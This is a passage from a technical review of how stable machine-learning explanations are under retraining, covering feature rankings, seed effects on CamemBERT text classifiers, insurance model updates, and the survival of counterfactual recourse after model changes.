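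The number of available features also affects comparisons between datasets. Two random rankings of p features have d/p of their first d features in common on average, so their average overlap to depth ten is 5.5/p. That is 0.42 for the wine data with 13 features, 0.10 for the spam data with 57, and 0.001 for Riboflavin. Most methods scored about 0.9 on the wine data, which is still high after correcting for chance (0.83), but some of the difference between datasets comes from their number of features. This also makes a link between stability and accuracy harder to detect. Comparisons between methods on the same dataset are much fairer, because every method is scored on its top ten features. The forest's lead over linear models is therefore more convincing than the linear models' lead over trees in Guidotti and Ruggieri's experiment.

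### Forests, permutation and averaging

The most striking result was on the DNase data, where permutation importance on random forests had an average overlap above 0.9 and every other method was below 0.3, including the impurity score of the same kind of forest. The difference between the two forest scores must come from the explanation method, because the models and their accuracy were the same.

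It may also be an artefact. In a forest with very many features, shuffling one of them often changes no prediction, so its permutation importance is exactly zero. If fewer than ten features had non-zero scores and the software listed tied features in column order, it would fill the remaining places in the top ten with the same columns every time. Counting the zero scores would show whether this happened.

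Gan and colleagues' preference for permutation importance over Shapley values also conflicts with the breast tumour results of Caraker and her co-authors, who found far more unstable feature pairs with permutation importance than with SHAP. But Caraker's group counted all 435 pairs, including those containing unimportant features with permutation scores close to zero, whereas Gan and colleagues looked only at the top ten features. Gan and colleagues also describe averaging Shapley values over cases without mentioning absolute values. If they averaged the signed values, positive and negative contributions would largely cancel and leave a ranking that is mostly noise.

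It is less surprising that random forests do well on average, because a forest already averages many retrained trees. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) supports this explanation more directly by comparing the importance scores of an ensemble of models with scores calculated separately from its members. The ensemble gave more consistent rankings across splits of the data, for both neural networks and random forests and at every sample size tested. Averaging therefore seems to stabilise the ranking of features, but it produces a model that nobody can read.

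### When the measure decides the winner

A study of medical shipments shows how much results can depend on the measure. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether 5,964 consignments went by air or surface. The 47 features were four quantities, such as weight and unit price, and 43 yes-or-no indicators for destination and product type. They trained each model on 20 random samples, each containing 80% of the data, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

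Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between fits, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for random forests and gradient boosting. But for the top five features, boosting and forests were the most stable, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76. They were also the most accurate, at about 87% against 84% for logistic regression. Whether the more accurate models appear more or less stable therefore depends on whether all the features are compared or only the top five.

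Both results arise because the tree ensembles relied heavily on the four quantities, which again ranked near the top, and gave many indicators almost no weight. The order of those low-weight indicators is mostly noise, which lowers a correlation that counts every rank equally. A Jaccard similarity of 0.80 would result if the same four features were always in the top five and the fifth matched in 40% of pairs. Logistic regression spread more of its weight over destinations and product types, so more features could reach the top places.

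The Jaccard figure is the relevant one for someone who will read only the first five features. The models also relied on these top features. Replacing the five that SHAP ranked highest with their average values changed the predicted probabilities by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for five random features. However, Balfaqih and Arief computed the rankings from 100 test shipments that changed with each split, and they estimated the SHAP values from random combinations of features. Some of the instability, particularly among the minor features, may come from this sampling rather than from the models.

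Explanations also differed between kinds of model, even when they were stable within one kind. The top five features of different models had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44, and for one pair it was 0.11. Switching from logistic regression to boosting may therefore change the explanation more than retraining either model.

### Insurance models after an update

Counting features or comparing ranks treats a large change in a model and a trivial one alike. Côté and Côté avoid this by measuring how far the fitted effects themselves move. Their measure applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, plus functions of some pairs of features. For each policyholder, they take the difference between the old and new value of every function, square it, and add up the squares. The average over n policyholders is

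MSS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ [fⱼ,new(xᵢ) − fⱼ,old(xᵢ)]²,

where j runs over single features and pairs. A term that one model leaves out counts as zero. The square root, RMSS, is on the logarithmic scale that these models use for predictions. If a policyholder's vehicle-age effect rises by 0.1 and the region effect falls by 0.1, the prediction stays the same but the policyholder adds 0.02 to the sum.

Unlike the 0/1 correlation, which rewarded ridge for keeping every feature, this measure gives no credit for doing so. But it still favours rigid models, since one that predicted the same cost for everybody would have no effects that could change. It can also mislead when a few values dominate. For claim frequency in a second French dataset, the additive model's RMSS was 4.17, although its predictions changed by only 5% on average. Either a few extreme policyholders or large effects that cancelled one another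 must account for most of that distance.

Côté and Côté used three datasets of 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders and modelled the number of claims, the size of claims and the total cost. They trained the first version of each model on about half of the records, and the second on those same records plus 43% more. The table gives the results for the number of claims in the Belgian dataset, which has 163,212 policyholders. Deviance measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much predictions changed under two other ways of updating the models.

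| Model | RMSS | Deviance | Average change in prediction | With the old tuning | Built on the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.02 | 0.5371 | 1.7% | – | 1.7% |
| Generalised additive model | 0.16 | 0.5368 | 3.2% | – | – |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.11 | 0.5346 | 6.1% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| XGBoost | – | 0.5327 | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

With standard retraining, the more accurate models gave less stable predictions. XGBoost's deviance was only 0.8% lower than the linear model's, but its predictions moved more than four times as much. An insurer might reasonably prefer the linear model on these figures.

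Much of XGBoost's instability came from tuning, however. Standard retraining included a new search for the best settings, which changed the maximum depth of XGBoost's trees from three to five. Keeping the old settings reduced the average change in predictions from 7.5% to 4.0% without hurting accuracy. The boosting machine's RMSS fell from 0.108 to 0.072, while its deviance rose by 0.1%. Standard retraining therefore changed the data for all the models, but only the flexible models could also change in size.

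The final column shows results for a procedure that fits the new model only to what the old model's predictions left unexplained. It brought XGBoost's changes close to those of the linear model, again without a loss of accuracy on these data. Across all datasets and outcomes, it cut the boosting machine's structural change by about half or more in eight of nine cases, usually while increasing deviance by less than 1%.

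The Norwegian data reversed the usual order: for the number of claims, the boosting machine had a more stable structure than the linear model (an RMSS of 0.032 against 0.042) but a deviance about 3% higher. All four features were categorical, so the linear model could already give each category its own effect. Each of these figures comes from one simulated update, so some of the closer comparisons could change with another random division of the records.

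### Putting the experiments side by side

The experiments also differ in how much they changed the training data. If two training sets of equal size share a fraction s of their cases, the average of any quantity differs between them by √(1 − s) times as much as between two separate samples. The second column of the table gives this factor, or the equivalent for the insurance study, whose samples were unequal in size. Bootstrapping simulates drawing separate samples, so its factor is about 1.

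| Study | Disturbance compared with separate samples | What the researchers compared | Equal number of features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and Ruggieri | 0.3 | which features the model uses | no |
| Liu and Udell | 1.0 | order of the top ten | mostly |
| Gan and colleagues | 0.55 | overlap of the top ten | mostly |
| Balfaqih and Arief | 0.45 | order of all 47, and the top five | yes |
| Côté and Côté | 0.4 | size of the fitted effects | no |

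The factor is only a rough guide for trees, which can change abruptly, but most of these experiments were clearly a milder test than retraining on an entirely new sample. None tested a real change in the population. Their stability scores are therefore probably too high for a user who replaces last year's data with this year's.

The results for linear models can be reconciled because the studies used different data and measures. In the insurance data, with many thousands of policyholders and no feature selection, the fitted effects barely changed. Gan and colleagues ranked coefficients, often with far fewer cases and many more features, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two coefficients of similar size. A linear model's effects can therefore be stable even when its ten top-ranked features are not. Stable effects matter more to an insurer setting prices, and stable rankings matter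 more to a biologist choosing which ten genes to study.

None of the five experiments isolates the effect of compactness. A linear model, a tree and a forest differ in form, in how they select features and in how much averaging they do, as well as in size. Guidotti and Ruggieri came closest by varying the size limit of C4.5, but they compared the number of nodes across fits rather than the features at those nodes. A cleaner test would grow trees of 5, 10 and 20 leaves on the same resampled data, use a chance-corrected index to compare the features selected across resamples at each size, and measure accuracy as well.

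## Neural networks trained again with a different random seed

A neural network's explanation can change even if the training data stay the same and only the seed differs. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds on each of seven datasets, including film reviews, news and hospital notes. They compared the networks' attention scores, which are the weights a network places on each word. On some datasets, they also used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's representation, and LIME.

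All three kinds of explanation differed between seeds. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed. The attention results looked similar with 100 seeds. If each network's top fifth of the words had been chosen at random, 80–90% would have differed, depending on how the difference is counted. The lists therefore overlapped much more than chance would predict, but not enough for one network's list to represent the others.

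Some of this disagreement may have other causes, because LIME itself samples at random and the networks were not equally accurate. For one type of network, accuracy on tweets about drug side effects had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points across seeds, so some comparisons may have been between a good model and a worse one. Madhyastha and Jain found that averaging the weights over the course of training made both the accuracy and the explanations more consistent. Averaging usually lowered accuracy little or not at all, although one network lost 1.5 points on diabetes records.

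### Two hundred classifiers of French news

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, dealt with the accuracy problem by comparing only models that performed about equally well. The models had to tell opinion pieces from news reports in a set of 10,000 articles by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. The researchers took CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 8,000 of the articles. They did this 200 times with different seeds.

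The seed controlled the starting weights of a small classifier on top of CamemBERT, the order of the articles, and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that earlier research had not established which sources of randomness matter most. All 200 runs began with the same pretrained weights, so this was a milder test than training from scratch.

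Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers kept the 100 most accurate models, which ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%. By their test, the gap of 12 articles between the best and worst of these models fell just short of statistical significance (z = 1.94, against a threshold of 1.96). They explained only the texts that all 100 models put in the same class, so neither accuracy nor the prediction was a reason to prefer one model's explanation over another's.

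The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output, dividing the credit at each layer among the neurons that contributed, until every word has a score. The method uses no random sampling, so any differences between explanations must come from the models.

For two short news texts, explanations from different models had correlations of about 0.15 and 0.42. Including the less accurate models, for a total of 200, gave 0.15 and 0.39, so those models did not cause the disagreement. In a report about a parliamentary motion, two models gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three correctly classified the report as news, but a reader would conclude from the explanations that the first two judge an article by its style and the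 third by its subject.

### Shorter explanations, fewer trained weights

"Simple" can mean an explanation with fewer words or a model with fewer weights to train, and Bogaert and colleagues varied both in their later paper on stability metrics. They cut each explanation to its k highest-scoring words, and they compared full fine-tuning with a "frozen" version that keeps CamemBERT's own weights fixed and trains only the small classifier on top. They measured agreement by correlating each model's explanation with the mean explanation.

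For a text of 51 words, agreement rose until the explanations had about seven words and then levelled off, so very short explanations were the least reproducible. A likely reason is that a short list depends more on near-ties. If two words score 0.31 and 0.30, a small change can replace the whole of a one-word explanation, whereas a seven-word explanation would probably include both. The size effect that distorts Jaccard similarity does not explain the result, because random explanations score about zero on this measure of agreement at every length.

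Bogaert (2025), in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, found the same pattern for the fully fine-tuned models on four short and four long texts. Agreement was lowest for the shortest explanations and levelled off at about 0.7 for short texts and 0.5 for long ones. These figures overstate how well two retrained models agree, because they compare each model with an average. If each explanation is the shared mean plus independent noise, the correlation between two models is the square of the figure, or about 0.5 for short texts and 0.25 for long ones.

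Freezing had a much larger effect than changing the length. Across 100 seeds, the frozen models' seven-word explanations of the 51-word text used only ten different words, three more than the minimum possible. On average, each of the ten words appeared in 70% of the explanations. The fully fine-tuned models' explanations used most of the text.

A count of all the words used by 100 models can exaggerate instability. Suppose every model chose the same six words and picked the seventh at random from the other 45. Together, the models would use about 46 of the 51 words, even though any two of them shared at least six out of seven. The correlations are better evidence, and they also show that the frozen models agreed more at every explanation length.

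### Whether stability cost accuracy

Bogaert and Standaert report the accuracy of both versions in *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*. They also tested quantised models, with weights rounded to four bits after training. The table also includes the 2024 study's logistic regression, which used 19 features of the text, such as the proportions of adjectives and negations.

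| Model | Bits open to fine-tuning | Accuracy | Explanations across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT, fully fine-tuned | 3.5 billion | 96.0% | least stable |
| The same, quantised | 74 million | 96.7% | about as unstable |
| CamemBERT, frozen | 18 million | 96.0% | much more stable |
| The same, quantised | 2.4 million | 95.2% | more stable than either fine-tuned version |
| Logistic regression | – | 88.9% | identical |

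On this task, freezing made the explanations more stable without reducing accuracy. On French film reviews, however, Bogaert, Jean and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-Tuning is not (Always) Overfitting Artifacts* that the frozen model was right 94.3% of the time and the fine-tuned one 97.1%, so freezing almost doubled the error rate. They did not measure stability across seeds on the reviews, so we don't know how freezing affected it there.

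The frozen model's explanations of the reviews were also harder to understand. The fine-tuned model gave more weight to opinion words such as "magnificent", "touching" and "to avoid", while the frozen model gave more weight to "animation", "aged" and "Besson", the name of a director. An explanation can stay the same after every retraining and still do little to explain why a review is positive.

Logistic regression gave identical explanations with every seed but was about seven points less accurate than CamemBERT. The gap was larger on articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, where logistic regression scored 76.8% and the best CamemBERT model 90.5%. Adding nine features suggested by CamemBERT's explanations raised logistic regression's score on *Le Soir* to 80.6% without making its explanations depend on the seed. This stability is only weak evidence that simplicity makes explanations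 reproducible, because the training problem is convex, and training on different articles might have changed the coefficients.

### What freezing does and does not simplify

The number of trainable bits did not predict stability. Quantising the fine-tuned model cut that number by a factor of almost 50 but left the explanations about as unstable as before. The 200 models had already diverged during training, before they were quantised, so storing their weights less precisely would not make them more similar.

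Freezing instead prevents most of the network from diverging. But a frozen CamemBERT still uses all 110 million weights to make a prediction, so it is no more compact than a fine-tuned one. Bogaert and Standaert argue that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it. CamemBERT's pretrained weights are themselves the result of one random training run, and all the frozen models share them. If its developers pretrained it again with another seed, the explanations might change as much as under full fine-tuning. Bogaert and Standaert did not run that experiment, which would require far more computation.

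The two versions also differed in training time. The frozen models' classifiers went through the data 20 times and the fine-tuned models only twice, so the classifiers may have had more time to settle on similar solutions. Training both versions until they stopped improving would show how much this matters.

The stability is still useful to someone who builds many classifiers on one fixed language model. An auditor could retrain a classifier with another seed and expect to see mostly the same words, but could no longer rely on this once the supplier replaced the language model.

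### One clue or many

Bogaert's thesis also includes an artificial task with only one possible short explanation. Bogaert generated 10,000 ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James", and trained models to identify which name each sentence contained. All 100 models he compared were 100% accurate, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the weight on the name. A large network can therefore give a short and reproducible explanation if the data contain only one clue.

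Shuffling the words or adding a full stop to every sentence made the explanations slightly less stable, even though the name alone was still enough for the models to classify the sentences. The full stop drew some of the weight to the last word. Stability fell further when Bogaert replaced "James" with a random word. The models could then recognise the second class only by the absence of "John", which no highlighted word can show, and agreement for that class fell to about 0.7.

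Real tasks showed a similar difference. Explanations were more stable for models that sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8% accuracy than for the news classifiers. Bogaert suggests this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, although the abstracts were also shorter and in a different language. If he is right, the stability of a short explanation depends partly on how many other short explanations would have fitted equally well, as with near-duplicate features in a table.

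People also disagree about which words matter. Bogaert asked 42 French speakers to classify 60 extracts from newspapers and broadcasters' websites and highlight the words that had led to their decision. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* that models' explanations are not systematically more variable than people's. Perfect agreement is therefore too much to expect on a task as subjective as recognising opinion. But the comparison with people doesn't help someone who receives one explanation from one model, because another seed might have produced a different explanation.

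### Two explanations from logistic regression?

Bensmail (2026) claims in *EvoXplain* that even logistic regression can produce several distinct explanations when trained repeatedly on the same data. She trained 1,000 models on each of ten random splits of the breast tumour data, and did the same with COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. She then clustered the models by their average absolute SHAP values. In every split of both datasets, the models formed two well-separated groups with about the same accuracy.

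This happened because Bensmail varied C, the setting that controls the strength of the ridge penalty, from 0.01 to 100 between runs. The seed did not cause it, since the solver was deterministic. When she fixed C at 1, all 1,000 explanations fell into a single group. The experiment therefore shows that the explanation depends on a setting the analyst has to choose.

The evidence for two distinct groups is weaker, because the method can create them. Before clustering, it subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the result to length 1. Suppose four models divide importance between two features as 59/41, 53/47, 47/53 and 41/59, which are evenly spaced and form no groups. Subtracting the average of 50/50 leaves (9, −9), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−9, 9). After rescaling, the first two become (0.71, −0.71) and the last two become (−0.71, 0.71), so they form two perfectly separated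 groups. Real explanations have more features and follow a curve, so the effect would be less extreme, but a gradual change with C could easily look like a choice between two explanations.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the design. Bensmail reports that both groups contain models from the whole range of C, and takes this as evidence that the groups do not simply reflect the penalty. But on fixed data, each value of C gives one solution and nearby values give nearby solutions, so models with almost the same C should have almost the same explanation. The average C in most groups was between 10 and 12, close to the 10.9 expected if C were unrelated to the groups. A mismatch between the recorded settings and the explanations would produce this pattern, but that is only a guess, and Bensmail does not resolve the contradiction.

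The choice of penalty can still matter a great deal to individuals. In one split of the tumour data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each group. One gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant and the other gave it 4%. The probabilities differed by more than 30 percentage points for 15 of about 171 test cases, although the two models had similar overall accuracy. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation would rarely change it this much from one retraining to the next, so these figures are closer to a worst case. They fit with the insurance results, in which searching again for the best settings caused much of XGBoost's instability.

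Bensmail also found two groups among random forests, which do depend on the seed. However, according to her description of the set-up, the forests' settings varied too, including the number and depth of the trees, so the result can't show how much the seed alone would have changed the explanations.

### Explaining matches unlike the training data

Researchers may also need to explain a model's predictions for cases that differ from its training data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,396 matches from the top five European leagues to predict goal difference from 17 counts of events such as shots, passes and tackles. They then used the same models to explain 17 matches played by one university team in Taiwan. They trained each model with five seeds and compared the rankings of the features by SHAP value.

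| Model | Average error on elite matches (goals) | Rank correlation between seeds, elite | Rank correlation between seeds, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.20 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network | 1.18 | 0.909 | 0.231 |

The neural network's ranking was fairly stable between seeds on elite matches but changed greatly on university matches. The random forest's ranking was almost the same every time on both. Its error was about 2% higher than the neural network's, so an analyst could get much more reproducible rankings with a small loss of accuracy. Neither model is compact. A single decision tree was the most readable model in the study, but its error was 1.77 goals, and the researchers did not test the stability of its explanations.

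The instability is more likely to come from extrapolation than from university football having no settled hierarchy of what matters, which is how Tsai and colleagues interpret it. None of the models learned from university matches, so their disagreement is poor evidence about how university football works. Some university matches had different lengths, which would take the event counts outside their usual range. Training on elite data does little to constrain the networks' predictions in such cases, so they can disagree, whereas a tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last split.

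Part of the fall from 0.909 to 0.231 could come from SHAP rather than from retraining the neural network. SHAP compares each match with a sample of background matches, and Tsai and colleagues used the same seed to train the network and draw this sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects, using one seed for training and another for the background sample.

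The forest's SHAP ranking was nearly the same after every retraining, but it did not always agree with a second ranking, based on how much the prediction moved when the researchers changed one event count at a time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 on elite matches but only 0.42 on university matches. The researchers also did not report how well the forest predicted the university results, so its stable ranking may explain predictions that were wrong.

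## Smallest-change explanations after a model is updated

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision. A rejected loan applicant may find this more useful than knowing which features mattered, because it suggests what to do next. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) gives the example of a bank's model that turns down a 39-year-old with an income of $32,000 but would approve her if she earned $8,000 more. Formally, the counterfactual for an input x is the point x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among points that get the other decision. It differs from a minimal sufficient reason, which lists what must stay fixed to keep the decision.

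An applicant can take months to earn a raise or pay off a debt, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. Researchers therefore usually ask whether the old advice still works on the new model, rather than whether the new model would produce the same advice. Below, a counterfactual "survives" retraining if the new model also gives it the desired decision.

### Few features or a short distance

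The "smallest" change can mean the fewest features changed or the shortest distance moved. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) compares the advice three methods give the same rejected applicant. The table shows five of the eight inputs that the methods could change.

| Input | Now | Nearest point found | Integer programming | Close to real data |
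|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Monthly income ($) | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
| Real estate loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The first method changes all eight inputs slightly, and its advice includes having a negative number of loans. The second changes only two, but one of those changes is paying late more often. Pawelczyk and colleagues call both methods "sparse", meaning that the distance is short, not that few inputs change.

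The distance depends on how the analyst scales the features. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that there is no natural way to convert between features measured in different units. The analyst has to choose, for example, whether an extra $8,000 of income is a bigger change than closing two credit cards.

### Just over the boundary

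The original proposal, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), describes the ideal counterfactual as one that alters values as little as possible. The smallest change that flips a decision ends just across the decision boundary, so a small shift of the boundary can flip the decision back.

Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.50 or more, an applicant scores 0.45, and every extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01. Suppose retraining shifts the threshold by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. If the applicant raises their score to m above the old threshold, the retrained model will approve them with probability Φ(m/0.02), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

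| Overshoot | Extra income needed | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $5,100 | 52% |
| 0.01 | $6,000 | 69% |
| 0.02 | $7,000 | 84% |
| 0.04 | $9,000 | 98% |

The smallest change has little better than a 50% chance of still working after the model is updated, and making it dependable requires the applicant to earn another $3,900. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) derives a formula of the same form for a different source of uncertainty, which is that people may not follow the advice exactly.

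In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) studied random forests retrained on the same data with new random choices. On most datasets, fewer than half of the closest counterfactuals remained valid, and on one with many features only about 20% did. This is probably because each tree's vote depends partly on chance, so a search for the nearest approved point tends to find points that this particular forest approves by chance.

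Forel and colleagues' remedy is to require more than a bare majority of the trees. If each tree independently votes for approval with probability p, the number of approving votes is binomial. For a 95% chance of surviving, p has to be about 58% in a forest of 100 trees but only about 53% in a forest of 1,000, so the larger, less compact forest needs a smaller majority. They estimate p from the share of votes in the existing forest and add a safety margin because that estimate is noisy. They report high survival for a small increase in distance, but found that lasting advice was harder to give when many features were important to the predictions.

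### Advice that resembles real cases

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals are more likely to survive a change of model if they resemble real people. They used two credit datasets, including HELOC, which has 8,291 applications for home equity credit. Two of their methods looked for counterfactuals close to the original record. The third searched among realistic records generated by a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to produce them.

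They generated advice from one model and tested whether it still worked on others with similar error, of the same type or a different one (linear models and random forests). The realistic advice still worked more often on almost all the models, but on the HELOC dataset it did slightly worse when the advice came from a random forest and the new model was linear. They report these rates only in graphs.

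The earlier example of two near-duplicate features suggests why realism could help. If the model is 3x₁, the smallest change that adds 3 to the score is to raise x₁ by 1 and leave x₂ alone. If retraining produces 3x₂ instead, that change adds nothing. Raising both features by 1 means changing two features instead of one, but it adds 3 under either model and is more like the data, in which the two features move together.

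Pawelczyk and colleagues claim that the shortest realistic change is less than twice as long as the shortest change overall if the generator is perfect. This is not true in general. Suppose feature B is zero in all real records, and the model approves anyone for whom A + 100B is at least 10. Someone with zero for both can get approval by raising B by 0.1, but has to raise A by 10 to stay realistic, which is 100 times as far.

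Forel and colleagues found that requiring counterfactuals to be plausible did not make them more likely to remain valid after the model was updated. The two results may be compatible, because a rule that only excludes outliers still allows a point right on the decision boundary, whereas the autoencoder placed counterfactuals well inside the region of correctly approved applicants. Much of the apparent benefit of realism may therefore come from the extra distance from the boundary.

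### Why distance is not enough in neural networks

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested whether moving a counterfactual further from the original input makes it safer. For each of six datasets, they trained a base network, computed counterfactuals by several methods, and checked them against 100 networks with different starting weights. They repeated the test with 100 networks trained from the same starting weights but with one training example removed.

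The table gives the share of counterfactuals that survived a change of starting weights, with the average distance moved in brackets.

| Method | German credit | Taiwanese credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in widening steps | 39% (1.02) | 76% (0.75) | 89% (0.32) |
| Penalty on distance | 44% (4.49) | 28% (2.65) | 39% (0.11) |
| Autoencoder, close to real data | 65% (7.15) | 80% (4.24) | 85% (1.35) |
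| Penalty on distance, then Stable Neighbor Search | 94% (6.23) | 96% (4.68) | 100% (1.71) |

On the Taiwanese credit dataset, the distance penalty produced counterfactuals more than three times as far from the original inputs as the gradient search did, yet far fewer of them remained valid after the model was updated. On a seizure dataset, removing a single training example invalidated 94% of the gradient search's counterfactuals. Black and colleagues note that finding a counterfactual is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example, an input altered just enough to fool a particular model.

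A linear model has one flat decision boundary, so moving straight away from it always increases the safety margin. A neural network's boundary bends and can surround separate regions, so moving away from one part may bring a person closer to another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with a single hidden layer.

They also report that distance explained only 1–17% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because total distance combines the distance to the boundary with the distance beyond it. In the lender's example, an applicant who scores 0.20 has to move much further than one who scores 0.45, but if both stop at 0.501, both have a 52% chance. Total distance would predict failure poorly there too, even though the model is linear.

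Stable Neighbor Search searches near an existing counterfactual for a point where the network's confidence is high and its output changes slowly. In practice, it maximises the network's average output along a straight line from the all-zero input to the candidate. Its theory covers only retraining of the network's last layer and does not bound the failure rate, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. On HELOC, the method also increased the average distance to the counterfactual from 0.11 to 1.71.

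### Smoothness as a kind of simplicity

A model can also be simple in the sense that its output changes gradually and with little curvature as its inputs change. A smooth model isn't necessarily compact, because a smooth network can have as many weights as a jagged one. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how smoothness affects attributions rather than counterfactuals. Attributions and counterfactuals are related in practice, since an applicant who learns that low income was the main reason for a rejection will probably try to earn more.

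Their argument has two steps. First, if the training data change by a total distance D, the network's weights move by at most about

√(L·D/γ),

apart from a small constant. Here L is how fast the original model's output can change with its input, and γ is the weight decay, a ridge-like penalty on the network's weights. Second, the change in the gradients is at most the movement of the weights multiplied by a sensitivity factor. For a network with one hidden layer, this factor grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each neuron. Heavier weight decay and smoother activations should therefore both stabilise explanations. The proof assumes that training has a unique best solution, which neural networks generally lack.

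Meyer and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 50 neurons. For one dataset, on life expectancy by country, they trained on records before 2012 and then retrained from scratch on all years. They kept the same starting weights, so the results exclude the effect of the random seed. ReLU, the usual activation function, has a sharp corner at zero, and softplus is a rounded version of it.

| Setting | Average change in gradients |
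|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Sharper softplus, weight decay 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Smoother softplus, weight decay 0.001 | 0.076 |

The more stable models were about as accurate as the others. But the hundredfold improvement from weight decay probably exaggerates the benefit, because a heavy penalty flattens the model and shrinks all its gradients, and small gradients can differ only by small amounts. The overlap between the top five features does not depend on the overall size of the gradients, and it also improved with weight decay and smoother activations on the HELOC data with added noise.

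The explanation method mattered even more. With ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, plain gradients gave the same top five features with the same signs for 3% of the life expectancy cases. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input, did so for 90%.

A smoother model can require a larger change to keep a counterfactual valid after retraining. Suppose the lender's new model is flatter, so that $1,000 of income adds 0.005 to the score instead of 0.01. If the threshold is as variable as before, the applicant needs $8,000 of extra income for the safety margin of 0.04, instead of $4,000. A smoother model would help this applicant only if its threshold also moved less on retraining. Stable Neighbor Search looks specifically for a flat region where the model already predicts approval with high confidence.

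### What current methods achieve

Many newer methods build in a margin against retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six of them and two simpler baselines on four datasets. They trained five small neural networks per dataset and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled data, flipped labels, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights. The table gives average survival over all eight kinds, with the distance moved in brackets.

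| Method | Breast tumours | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 method | 68% (1.16) | 52% (0.44) |
| APΔS, guards against small weight changes | 59% (0.69) | 95% (0.36) |
| Nearest training case with the desired decision | 95% (1.55) | 83% (0.86) |
| BetaRCE, checks 32 retrained models | 97% (1.86) | 98% (0.92) |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% (1.92) | 100% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% (2.62) | 100% (1.37) |

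RobX moves a candidate counterfactual towards a real training case until the model's output is high and steady for similar inputs. BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), uses a sample of retrained models to estimate a lower limit on the chance that a counterfactual survives retraining. On HELOC, both methods produced counterfactuals about twice as far from people's original data as the 2017 method did. The strict version of RobX produced counterfactuals that were further away still, but not usefully more likely to survive.

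A guarantee against one kind of change may offer little protection against another. On the tumour data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived new starting weights. The small changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for new starting weights and 4.9% for resampled data. APΔS did much better on HELOC, probably because Kostrzewa and Zięba set it to guard against weight changes about six times as large.

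On HELOC, APΔS also required smaller changes from people than the 2017 method, although its advice was much more likely to remain valid after the model changed. Some of the extra change that robust advice seems to require may therefore come from poor searching. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, reach a similar conclusion for linear models. Their method computes the best possible advice against the worst model within a set distance of the current one. In one setting on small-business loans, its combined penalty for the size of the change and the risk of rejection was 0.32, against 1.25 for ROAR, an older method.

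They also counted the features changed, a measure missing from the benchmark. Guarding against larger model changes meant changing more features. With little weight on distance, ROAR changed every feature, whereas the optimal method usually needed at most one or two more than before. So robust advice tends to involve more changes, but a good search avoids most of the extra ones.

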